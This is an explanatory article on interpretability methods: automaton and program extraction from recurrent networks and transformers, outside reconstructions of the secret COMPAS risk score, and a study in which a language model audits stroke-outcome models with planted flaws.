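| JSON lists | 20,000 | `[0,F` | 441 | 100% |

The search found within seconds that the email network accepted `25.net`, an obvious mistake because an email address needs an @ sign. Random testing found no mistakes in the same network in 400 seconds. The network had classified 2,000 test strings correctly, which by the sampling bound puts its error below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. But the test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so the bound does not limit the network's error on strings that the generator rarely or never produced.

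For the digits network, L* proposed exactly the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. This automaton has seven states, counting the one for strings that have already broken the rule. An investigator who stopped there would have concluded that the network had learned the rule. The search took another 85 seconds to find the counterexample `aca11`, and L* then kept adding states until time ran out. Because the network made no mistakes on its 20,000 training strings, the intended automaton matches it on all of them. The 118-state automaton does too, so fidelity on the training strings cannot distinguish the two.

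These results are historical, and the benchmarks have become less informative because a perfect score on such small languages no longer distinguishes a good method from a very good one. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), whose method learns from recorded runs instead of queries, reports a fidelity of 100 on all seven Tomita languages and on seven variants whose symbols are numbers.

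### What carries over to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have replaced recurrent networks in most work on text. At each position, a transformer can use information from all the earlier symbols directly, through a mechanism called attention, rather than passing a state vector from one symbol to the next. Membership queries work as before, but the search for counterexamples needs a substitute for the state vector.

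Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, simulate the transformer with a continuous-state machine, then run L* on that machine. They describe the resulting transitions as a simulation rather than a true depiction of how transformers process formal languages. Adriaensen and Maene object that the simulating machine is a trained recurrent network, so the automaton's states correspond to that network's states, not the transformer's. They use the transformer's own activations, taken just before the output layer, and extract Moore machines, which are automata that can give each state a label other than "accept" or "reject".

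They trained small one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. The method recovered the intended machine in all three runs for five of the seven languages. The most important exception is parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, because it shows that extraction can recover the intended automaton even when the network hasn't learned it. The parity automaton is the two-state machine from the worked example with the accepting state switched. The transformers tracked parity correctly for only about the first 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the long strings they did no better than guessing. Yet the extraction returned the correct parity machine in two of three runs. It had checked only strings short enough for the transformer to classify correctly, and at length 100 the extracted machines agreed with the transformers about half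 the time.

Extraction was more useful when training had gone wrong in a systematic way. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on valid strings, a common practice. For the language of strings made entirely of 1s, these transformers scored 0% near the end of long test strings. The extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly and showed that they lacked the dead-end state a string should enter at its first 0. No training string reached that state, so nothing in training required the transformers to learn it. Sequence accuracy, a popular measure, would have hidden this flaw because it ignores everything a network predicts after the first symbol the network marks as invalid.

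### Programs instead of automata

An automaton describes which strings a transformer accepts, but the transformer may compute its answer quite differently. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs meant to follow the transformer's own computation. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They select earlier positions, combine the values found there, and apply a function at each position.

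Huang and colleagues first rewrite the transformer's weights as a program. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale activations between layers, can be replaced by linear operations. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, the program has 16,201,616 lines. They then remove lines that hardly affect the output and try to replace the remaining functions with simple standard ones. For this transformer, three lines remained. They count an extraction as successful if the program gives the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

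One program extracted from a transformer handles parentheses nested at most four deep. An automaton for this language would move up and down through five depth states. The program instead computes what share of the symbols so far are opening and closing parentheses, and allows a closing one only if opening ones outnumber closing ones. A correct automaton would therefore have perfect fidelity but misrepresent how the transformer works.

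The researchers trained their transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and compared the extracted programs with the models on strings of up to 150. The method's success depended heavily on whether a transformer still worked on the longer strings. For eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, at least one transformer did, and the method extracted programs from those transformers. It failed on the other three tasks, including parity, where the best transformer's accuracy fell from 93.9% on short strings to 63.2% on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. Among 17 formal languages, the method succeeded on 9 of the 14 where the transformer worked on longer strings and on none of the other three.

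Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on transformers that do not generalise to the models themselves, which probably contain no short program. That is plausible, but it does not explain the five failures on transformers that did generalise. One of those five involved the language of strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four. The transformer classified it perfectly at every length tested, and a four-state automaton describes it completely. A failed extraction may therefore reflect the form of program that the method looks for, or its assumption about normalisation, rather than complicated behaviour.

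### When no small automaton exists

L* is guaranteed to return a small automaton only if one exists. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives the Myhill–Nerode theorem as the basis of L*. By this theorem, a language has a finite automaton exactly when its strings fall into finitely many classes. Two strings are in the same class if adding the same ending to both never puts one in the language and leaves the other out, and the smallest automaton has one state per class. The language of balanced parentheses has infinitely many classes, because each number of open parentheses needs a different ending. L* can therefore only submit larger and larger approximations of it. A person who sees the candidates handle nesting to depth 1, then 2, then 3 may guess the general rule, but none of the candidates expresses it.

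Even with a limit on depth, the number of states can grow very large. With two kinds of bracket, the automaton has to record which kinds are open and in what order. That takes 2,047 states for a depth of 10 and more than two million for a depth of 20, not counting the state for invalid strings. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) finds the same exponential growth for a class of nested grammars, although a transformer can process them level by level through its layers. L* remains polynomial in the number of states, but that helps little when there are millions of them.

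Scattered errors enlarge the automaton in a different way. If a network follows a simple rule with a few irregular exceptions, every exception is a genuine counterexample, and L* adds states to fit it. L* has no equivalent of Trepan's size limit, which trades some fidelity for a readable tree. For the digits network, a reader would learn more from the intended seven-state automaton with a list of known exceptions than from the 118-state one.

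Language models add a further difficulty because they assign probabilities to strings instead of accepting or rejecting them. Weighted automata can represent these probabilities with numbers attached to their transitions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) claims to prove that a recurrent network with running totals can exactly compute the attention of a decoder-only transformer, the type used in most language models. A weighted automaton then approximates that recurrent network within stated error bounds. The paper also describes a way to test the result using only the model's outputs, but its formal guarantees cover a restricted architecture.

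Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could capture a whole language model, because the training data are too varied, but they think a model may contain smaller programs for particular tasks. The best candidate is the induction head, which researchers have found in language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what came after it. Their method extracted the same mechanism as a short program from a small transformer trained to copy strings, but they have not yet tried the method on a language model.

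## COMPAS: reconstructing a secret risk score from its outputs

Trepan and L* both need to send new queries to the model. The outsiders who tried to work out how COMPAS scores criminal defendants could not submit new cases. They had only a file of people the software had already scored.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that American courts use in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, now does business as equivant and keeps the formulas secret. The software takes a defendant's questionnaire answers and criminal record and produces several scores from 1 to 10. The general score represents the risk of any new offence within two years, and the violent score represents the risk of a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. For each score,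 the software starts with a raw score that can take any value and converts it to the 1-to-10 scale by comparison with a local population.

### What ProPublica obtained

In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation that accused COMPAS of racial bias. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, collected criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the records to the scores by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

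The resulting file held each person's scores, age, sex, race, prior offences and any new arrest within two years. It lacked most of the answers to the 137-item questionnaire. ProPublica noted that race is not among the items. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items concern a defendant's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of black defendants but only 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. To see whether other differences between the groups explained this gap, the reporters fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a medium or high score from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs were race, sex, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, any new offence within two years, and age group (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45). In this model, a white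 man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest has an 18% chance of a medium or high score, while an otherwise identical black man has a 26% chance. This is the source of the widely quoted figure that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company equivant rejected the charge of bias, and much of the dispute that followed was about how to define fairness. Two research groups gave different answers to a separate question, whether a regression on recorded scores can reveal what the formula depends on.

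### One model for the scores, another for the outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a method for investigators who have only recorded scores and outcomes. It uses additive models, which have the form

prediction = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(prior offences) + f₃(charge) + …

Each f is a curve that shows how much one input adds to or subtracts from the prediction. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Tan and colleagues build each curve from many short decision trees, so it can bend to fit the data, and a reader can still plot and inspect it.

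The method fits one additive model, the surrogate, to the black box's scores and a second to the true outcomes, using the same people and inputs for both. It then subtracts the second model's curves from the first's. Suppose a bank's surrogate adds 0.5 for self-employed applicants, while the model fitted to actual defaults adds only 0.2. The difference of 0.3 means the bank's score overstates the risk of self-employment relative to the repayment records. Subtraction works because both models are sums over the same inputs, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

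The two models must also use the same scale. The outcome model works in log odds, and COMPAS scores already rise in a nearly straight line with the log odds of a new arrest. Some other scores don't, such as one used by the Chicago police, where actual risk barely changes up to a score of about 350 and then climbs sharply. For such scores, Tan and colleagues first apply a rising curve that straightens the relation, a step they call calibration. Calibration assumes that the score was meant to track risk evenly. If a lender's score overstated the risk of everyone near the top of the scale, calibration would remove this error before the models were compared.

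Some differences between the curves will be due to chance. The researchers therefore refit both models on many random splits of the data and compute a 95% confidence interval for each difference:

(s − o) ± 1.96 × √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2·Cov(s, o))

Here s and o are the heights of the score curve and the outcome curve at one value of an input, such as age 50. Using the same splits for both models narrows the interval, because an unusual sample then tends to move both curves in the same direction, which makes the covariance positive. Each interval applies to one value at a time, so a reader who scans 50 ages should expect a few false alarms.

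### Scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police is carrying a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The researchers applied the formula to 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 recorded inputs. The surrogate recovered all three weights and gave the other inputs zero weight.

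The Chicago score estimated a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. The city had released 16 inputs and said that the score used only eight of them. The surrogate's curves had clear slopes for those eight and were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex. The unused inputs did help the outcome model predict shootings, so the police could have used them but apparently chose not to.

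These are good results, but both tests were easier than the COMPAS case. The New York formula is additive, so even a plain linear regression recovered it exactly. More importantly, the data in both tests contained every input the score used, so neither test could show how the method performs when some inputs are missing.

The third data set consisted of loans issued from 2007 to 2011 by Lending Club, an online lender whose formula the researchers did not know. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than in later years. The effect was much smaller in the surrogate. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender updated its score slowly as economic conditions changed.

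### What the curves showed for COMPAS

The curves for the COMPAS score and the outcome nearly coincided for prior offences. For age, they overlapped from 20 to 70 but separated at both ends. The surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, whereas the outcome model put the risk highest at the youngest ages. Relative to outcomes, the surrogate overestimated risk for black defendants and for women, and underestimated it for white defendants and for men.

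Some of these differences involve few people. Of the fewer than 7,000 defendants with outcomes in the file, about 3% (some 200 people) were aged 18 to 20, and about 0.5% (some 35) were over 70.

The outcome data have problems too. A new arrest is not the same as a new crime, and Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination against black people may have biased the outcomes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the data ProPublica assembled to study reoffending within two years. Such errors affect the outcome curves more than the score curves, because the scores came directly from the county. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues) criticises researchers who use ProPublica's data as a standard benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

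The surrogate matched COMPAS poorly. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between a surrogate's prediction and the actual score.

| Score | Range | Additive surrogate's error | Random forest's error | Additive error as share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York stops | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 3% |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 2.60 | 2.48 | 8% |
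| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 22% |

An error of two points can turn a low score into a medium one. If all ten scores were equally common, always guessing the average would give an error of about 2.9, so the surrogate's R-squared would be only about 0.5. A random forest, which can represent far more complicated patterns than an additive model, did no better.

More data hardly helped either. The researchers found another 3,000 people with scores but no outcomes, and adding them reduced the error from 2.00 to 1.98. Training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1. Since neither a more flexible model nor more cases improved the match much, the file probably lacks inputs that COMPAS uses.

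Tan and colleagues also devised a statistical test for missing inputs. Suppose a bank's score takes account of unpaid rent, but the investigator's file has no record of it. The surrogate will then be wrong about the scores of people who owe rent. Because unpaid rent also predicts default, the outcome model will be wrong about the same people's risk of default. The two models should therefore tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

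This test can miss an input that affects the score but not the outcome. If the bank's score depended on the first letter of an applicant's surname, the surrogate would make errors because of it, but the outcome model would not, since the letter doesn't affect repayment. The errors would not correlate, so the test would not detect the score's use of the letter, which an auditor would want to find.

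### How a missing input bends a curve

Missing inputs make a surrogate's predictions less accurate and can also make its curves wrong for the inputs it does have. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) raise this objection in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* against ProPublica, Tan and colleagues, and a third group that used linear models.

Take an invented score with the formula

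score = −0.05 × age + u

where u stands for everything that the investigator's file leaves out, such as answers about drug use and employment. Suppose that u tends to be lower for older people, with an average of 2 − 0.02 × age. An investigator who has only ages and scores will then find these averages:

| Age | Effect of age in the formula | Average u | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
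| 40 | −2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 60 | −3.0 | 0.8 | −2.2 |

The average score falls by 1.4 points for every 20 years of age, so a surrogate fitted to age alone has a slope of −0.07 instead of −0.05. It overstates the effect of age by 40% because it includes the effect of the missing answers. Collecting a million more records would make the investigator more certain of the wrong slope. Testing on new defendants from the same county would not expose the error, because −0.07 is the best slope for predicting their scores from age. If she could query the model freely, she could change the age, leave every other answer alone, and measure the slope of −0.05 directly.

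The same reasoning changes how to read the race curve that Tan and colleagues found. The curve shows that black and white defendants who look alike in the file get different scores on average. COMPAS has no question about race, so this difference cannot come from a race term in the formula. Presumably the defendants differ in inputs that the file lacks. Tan and colleagues included race because they argue that a model can be racially biased without having race as an input. But an auditor cannot tell from the curve which questions produce the disparity.

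### The lower edge of the scores

To work around the missing answers, Rudin and colleagues studied the lowest score at each age rather than the average.

Suppose that u in the invented formula is never negative and that at every age somebody has a u of zero. The lowest scores at ages 20, 40 and 60 are then −1, −2 and −3, which lie on a line with a slope of −0.05, whatever the average of u. The investigator can therefore read the effect of age from the lower edge of the data without seeing u.

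Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violent score as a weighted sum. Two inputs, current age and age at first arrest, have negative weights. The others have positive weights and are subscales, each of which combines several questionnaire items on a subject such as past violence. To read the effect of age from the edge, Rudin and colleagues needed three assumptions:

- The formula adds up separate contributions from the two ages and the subscales.
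- No subscale can lower the score.
- At most ages, the file includes somebody whose first arrest was at their current age and who has the lowest possible value on every subscale.

They could only partly check the last assumption. By their count, the general score depends on 26 questionnaire items besides the two ages, and they had four of them. For the violent score, they had 11 of 26. They had none of the items on work and education or on substance abuse.

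The lower edge is a curve that falls steeply for young defendants and then flattens, whereas the guide's formula would produce a straight line. Rudin and colleagues approximated the curve with straight segments, using about 100 people for each score.

| Raw score | Ages | Change per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33 | −0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| General | over 50 | −0.021 |
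| Violent | up to 22 | −0.205 |
| Violent | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Violent | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Violent | over 48 | −0.026 |

One more year of age therefore lowers a 20-year-old's violent score about eight times as much as a 55-year-old's. This is the combined effect of the two ages, because they are equal for the people on the edge.

The flattening could in principle be an artefact of the sample. If nobody aged 60 in the invented example had a u below 0.3, perhaps because few people are first arrested at 60, the lowest score at that age would be −2.7 instead of −3, and the edge would bend even though the true effect of age is a straight line. But an edge produced by chance would probably be ragged, and the one Rudin and colleagues found was smooth, with fewer than ten people clearly below it for each score.

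The two reconstructions disagree about the youngest defendants. Tan and colleagues' surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the lower edge is highest at the youngest ages. This could be because teenagers have unusually low values on the unrecorded questions, which would lower their average score even though the formula itself penalises youth. Tan and colleagues suggest instead that COMPAS may handle combinations of age and other inputs poorly and compensate by giving all very young people a lower risk. The recorded scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

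Rudin and colleagues also used their model of the formula to look for mistakes in individual scores. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violent score of 1. If only age can lower the score, an unrecorded questionnaire answer can explain a score that looks too high, but not one that looks too low. Rudin and colleagues suspect that someone entered the wrong data or left out part of the man's record, but the error may instead be in the public file. If 3.75% of ProPublica's matches are wrong, some 440 of its 11,757 defendants have incorrect records, and a search for the most contradictory cases will tend to find those defendants.

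### Race and the shape of the age curve

The age curve also matters for ProPublica's regression, which puts everyone aged 25 to 45 in one group. In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, age alone makes the raw general score about 0.34 points higher at 27 than at 33. The regression doesn't adjust for this difference, so its estimate of the effect of race will tend to include it.

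In 2016, ProPublica defended its regression by saying that black defendants were more likely to get high scores even after correcting for age, sex and criminal history. That defence depends on how well the regression corrects for age, and it does so badly because it divides defendants into three broad age groups.

To test whether race affected the score, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each raw score and tried to predict the remainder with four kinds of model, each with and without race as an input. Including race lowered the error for the general score only slightly, for example from 0.573 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.533 to 0.524 with a random forest. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are accounted for, because for every model that used race, they found another that was almost as accurate without it.

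However, a small change in error can correspond to a noticeable difference between groups. In the linear case, the mean squared error falls from about 0.328 to 0.316. For race to account for that fall, its contribution must have a standard deviation of roughly 0.11 points across defendants, so at least two racial groups must differ by 0.22 points or more. On the age curve, being four years younger has the same effect for someone under 33. This calculation is rough, and the missing items on work, education and drug use could produce the gap even if no question asks about race or was chosen as a stand-in for it.

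ProPublica's regression does not show that COMPAS uses race, and it probably overstates the gap between black and white defendants of the same age. Rudin and colleagues show that a formula without race could have produced similar scores. This is a weaker result than showing that defendants of different races with the same age and record get similar scores. They also mention a separate analysis of many close approximations of COMPAS, which found that some depended on race much more than others.

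### The company's reply

Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, answered in the same journal. Rudin and colleagues quote and respond to their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

Jackson and Mendoza objected that the practitioners' guide offers a "clearly informal description" of the violent score, and that explaining how the formula transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues replied that the guide prints an equation, which practitioners and reporters could reasonably take literally. They also read the objection as a sign that COMPAS transforms age nonlinearly. The objection is the best outside support for the age curve, but the company did not publish the transformation, so nobody could compare it with the curve.

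The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests. Rudin and colleagues had not realized this and had counted charges. One arrest can lead to several charges. They had originally found no clear link between criminal history and the general score after removing the effect of age, and had concluded that the dependence was weak. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a clearer lower edge appeared, so their earlier conclusion had depended partly on using the wrong count. They now thought that cleaner records might let them recover the effect of criminal history.

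Another objection was to Rudin and colleagues' claim that age has no further influence once the age curve is removed. They had compared models with and without current age, but every model still included age at first arrest, which correlates with current age. They replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. This does not fully answer the objection, because a model can still use one age as a substitute for the other.

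Northpointe added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues replied that this does not help the person being scored. They cited *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS as advice if the report containing the score warns them about the tool's limitations, including the secrecy of its weights.

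### Replacing the score instead of explaining it

Rudin draws a broader conclusion from this history. When decisions have serious consequences, she argues, courts and companies should use models that people can read, rather than black boxes with explanations attached. An explanation of a black box can be wrong without anyone noticing, as ProPublica's account of the role of age apparently was. A readable model needs no reconstruction. She and her co-authors give this example of a rule that a program learned from data:

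- Predict a new arrest if the person is a man aged 19 or 20.
- Predict one if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences.
- Predict one for anybody with more than three prior offences.
- Otherwise predict no arrest.

They don't recommend using this rule, but anyone can see what it does and criticise it.

The argument would be much weaker if readable models predicted less well. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones. Tan and colleagues' outcome models gave similar results. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. On the COMPAS data, a linear model scored 0.73, an additive model 0.74 and a random forest 0.73. Additive models also roughly matched random forests on the other three data sets.

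Readability also has practical benefits. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He could not get the decision changed because he couldn't show how the mistake had affected his score. Judges also need to know what a score includes. The general and violent scores leave out the current charge, so a man with no earlier offences who was charged with kidnapping received the lowest score, 1. A judge who doesn't know about this omission cannot tell whether to weigh the seriousness of the charge separately.

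One answer to Rudin is that COMPAS is a poor example of a complicated model. Rudin and colleagues report that Northpointe's reply described it as logistic regression with a few transformed inputs. If so, the formula may be quite easy to read, and the trouble came from secrecy. Publishing the weights would have prevented ProPublica's problem with age and the mix-up between arrests and charges. The case therefore strongly supports disclosure, but offers little evidence on whether a complicated model with a good explanation is worse than a simple one.

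Alexandra Chouldechova makes a different objection in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*. According to Rudin and colleagues, she argues that a simple model may not make it easier to detect bias from unrepresentative data. She also points to studies of a health-care algorithm and of commercial face-analysis systems, in which simple statistics on the results revealed unfairness without anyone reading the model. Rudin and colleagues respond that readability still helps people find typing errors, challenge a score in court and combine it with other information. That is a good reply, but in making it they concede that an auditor who wants to know whom a model harms may learn more from its results than from its formula.

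Their own experiment supports her on this point. They tested a very simple model, which predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false alarm rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, because the black defendants in the data were younger. Everyone can understand this model, but people can still disagree about whether it is fair. Rudin and colleagues accept this, and claim only that fairness is easier to debate when the formula is public.

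Chouldechova also raises the possibility that simpler models are less fair. The rejoinder answers that many different models usually predict about equally well, so a developer can search among them for one that is both simple and fair. The developer has to check for each problem whether such a model exists, and whether a simple model is as accurate as a complex one. In Eshbaugh's insurance data, a neural network clearly outperformed a linear regression, though a more flexible but still readable model might have closed some of that gap.

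Another argument for secrecy, which Rudin and colleagues take seriously, is that companies may not invest in a model that competitors can copy. They answer that academics already build equally accurate models of reoffending at no cost to the courts. By the time of their rejoinder, Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect the company's investment while letting defendants see how the model calculated their scores.

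## Stroke models with planted flaws, audited by a language model

Nobody outside the company could compare the reconstructions of COMPAS with the real formula, so the disagreement about its age curve is still open. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a method on a model with a planted flaw, a defect that somebody put there on purpose. If the method doesn't reveal the flaw, it has missed something real. The flaw provides a known right answer for at least part of the model, which is what Dembinsky and colleagues found missing from tests of surrogates. Language model researchers use the same idea when they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait.

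Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients fare, then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, look for the flaws. It could query the models but not see inside them.

### Eight models and 24 flawed copies

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. Liu and Yang used 25 facts recorded when each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure, drowsiness and the hours since the stroke began. They trained their models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and kept the 7,686 later patients for testing.

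The models predicted two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. The four models for each outcome were a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of gradient-boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and an additive model with terms for up to ten pairs of inputs. All eight models predicted about equally well.

They then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function to its output:

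flawed output = clean output + flaw(patient)

The output is in log odds, where 0 means a risk of 50% and −1 means a risk of 27%. Each model got one copy with each kind of flaw:

- **An under-predicted subgroup.** The flaw subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions. In one copy, these were patients who had recently taken aspirin and whose brain scan showed a visible infarct (tissue killed by the stroke). They made up 6% of the training patients.
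- **A reversed risk factor.** The flaw subtracts twice the factor's effect, which turns the effect upside down. In one clean model, drowsiness raised the log odds of death by about 0.77 on average. In the flawed copy, it lowered them by about the same amount.
- **An implausible step.** The flaw adds or subtracts 1 above some cut-off. One copy added 1 for everyone older than 69, so the predicted risk jumped between two otherwise identical patients aged 69 and 70.

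A program drew the subgroups, factors and cut-offs at random, within limits that kept the flaws from being trivial.

### The audit and its rules

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. Its only tool ran short programs that could get the model's prediction for any patient Astra invented. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 programs. Astra's task was to write a formula that reproduces the model's outputs, list the model's problems, and list relationships in the model that a doctor would not expect. The prompt did not mention planted flaws.

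Astra had to give all of this in a fixed format, so that a program could judge it by rules that Liu and Yang had set before the first audit. To count as finding a reversed factor, Astra had to name the factor. For a step, it had to give the right input and direction, with a cut-off close to the true one. For a subgroup, it had to report a shift of at least half the planted size, and the overlap had to be at least 0.5:

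overlap = (patients in both groups) / (patients in either group)

A blind test fails if the auditor can read the answer from its tool. Before the first audit, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages would have shown the code that adds the flaw, and fixed them. Afterwards, they checked all 1,219 programs that Astra ran in the query-only audits and found no attempt to look inside the tool or the model.

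### A close match with 128 terms

Astra's formulas matched the models' outputs with an average R-squared of 0.976. A mostly additive surrogate that Liu and Yang fitted for comparison scored 0.959. They call this measure faithfulness, but it measures only fidelity to the models' outputs on patients from the trial.

Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's surrogate, so they left less of the variation unexplained (2.4% instead of 4.1%). Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not understand such a long formula at a glance. The fit was worst for the neural networks, at 0.941, although the researchers had expected the trees to be hardest to describe.

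A high R-squared doesn't show that a formula includes the planted flaw. The analyst's surrogate has nearly the same form as the clean logistic regressions, so its errors on the flawed copies must come mostly from the flaws. It has no terms for the planted subgroups and cannot reproduce a sharp step, but its R-squared was still at least 0.968 on every logistic regression. Someone relying on that figure could overlook a group of patients whose predicted odds of dying are 63% too low.

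### Which flaws Astra found

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression for death with a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (trouble perceiving where things are). That effect was the smallest of those reversed, at 0.29 before reversal, while the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. The three audits of a model always agreed, so the 72 audits carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

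Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, but they knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors with the direction of each one's effect. Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and design its own search. The result is therefore good evidence that a language model can carry out a routine audit without anyone programming the steps, but not that it detects flaws better than a program does.

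### Long lists of problems

Astra reported 1,132 problems across the 96 audits. Liu and Yang's program checked 1,089 of them by querying the audited model, and generally required an average effect of at least 0.25 in the reported direction. It could not check the other 43, which concerned factors with no established direction. Of the reports it checked, 60% failed, while the researchers had expected at most 10%.

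They then sorted the failures into three groups, using definitions that they chose after seeing the results:

| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Real but too small | Real for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

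Most of the failed reports described small steps that were in the model. Boosted trees and the additive models are built to predict in steps, and Astra listed about 20 problems per audit for them, compared with 1.5 for the logistic regressions. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all.

The results behind that average differed greatly by kind of problem. Astra was wrong about whether a step existed 9% of the time, but wrong about whether a direction was reversed 55% of the time. At least 21 of the 22 direction reports that passed described planted reversals, so at most one of the 90 or so other direction reports passed. The direction errors are worrying because a hospital would probably take a report that a risk factor works backwards more seriously than a report of a small step.

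In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was the first problem on Astra's list. But 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also reported at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in six of those 21 audits and was not in the model at all in 11. A hospital that doesn't know whether its model is flawed therefore cannot assume that the first problem listed is real, but it can check every item by querying the model further, without patient data. Liu and Yang recommend having the language model propose problems and a program check them before anyone reads them.

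### Patterns in the model and patterns in patients

A flexible model learns some accidental patterns from its training data. An auditor who describes the model correctly will report these patterns too, even though they don't hold for patients in general. Liu and Yang tested this with the relationships Astra had listed as unexpected in the eight clean models. Merging repeated audits and removing established risk factors left 601 relationships.

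For each relationship, they fitted a logistic regression to the later patients, with all 25 inputs plus the proposed effect. The relationship held if the effect had the predicted direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They ran the same test on three other sets of candidates. One came from a regression scan, which searches the training data for strong effects without using the models. Another contained the strongest interactions in each model, and the last contained random pairs of inputs.

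| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed the same test on training patients | Of those, held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions | 348 | 35 (10%) | 79 | 18 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

The scan's 28% is not directly comparable with Astra's 11%, because the scan listed only its strongest candidates. The comparison is fairer among relationships that also passed the test on the training patients. Of these, 33% of Astra's and 30% of the scan's held in later patients, which are statistically indistinguishable rates. Of the 498 Astra relationships that failed the test, 34 (7%) held in later patients, about the same share as for random pairs, so the test discarded little of value.

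The two methods mostly found the same relationships. When Liu and Yang counted each relationship once per outcome, 19 of Astra's passed both tests, and the scan had found 16 of them. Training four kinds of model and questioning them at length added three relationships to those found by the scan, a simple search of the data. Astra's estimates of which relationships would hold were only slightly informative.

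Finding the same pattern in several models doesn't prove it is real either. In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained three networks on random resamples of the same simulated patient data. All three contained a negative interaction between two laboratory values, although the formula that generated the patients had no such interaction.

### Limits of the stroke test

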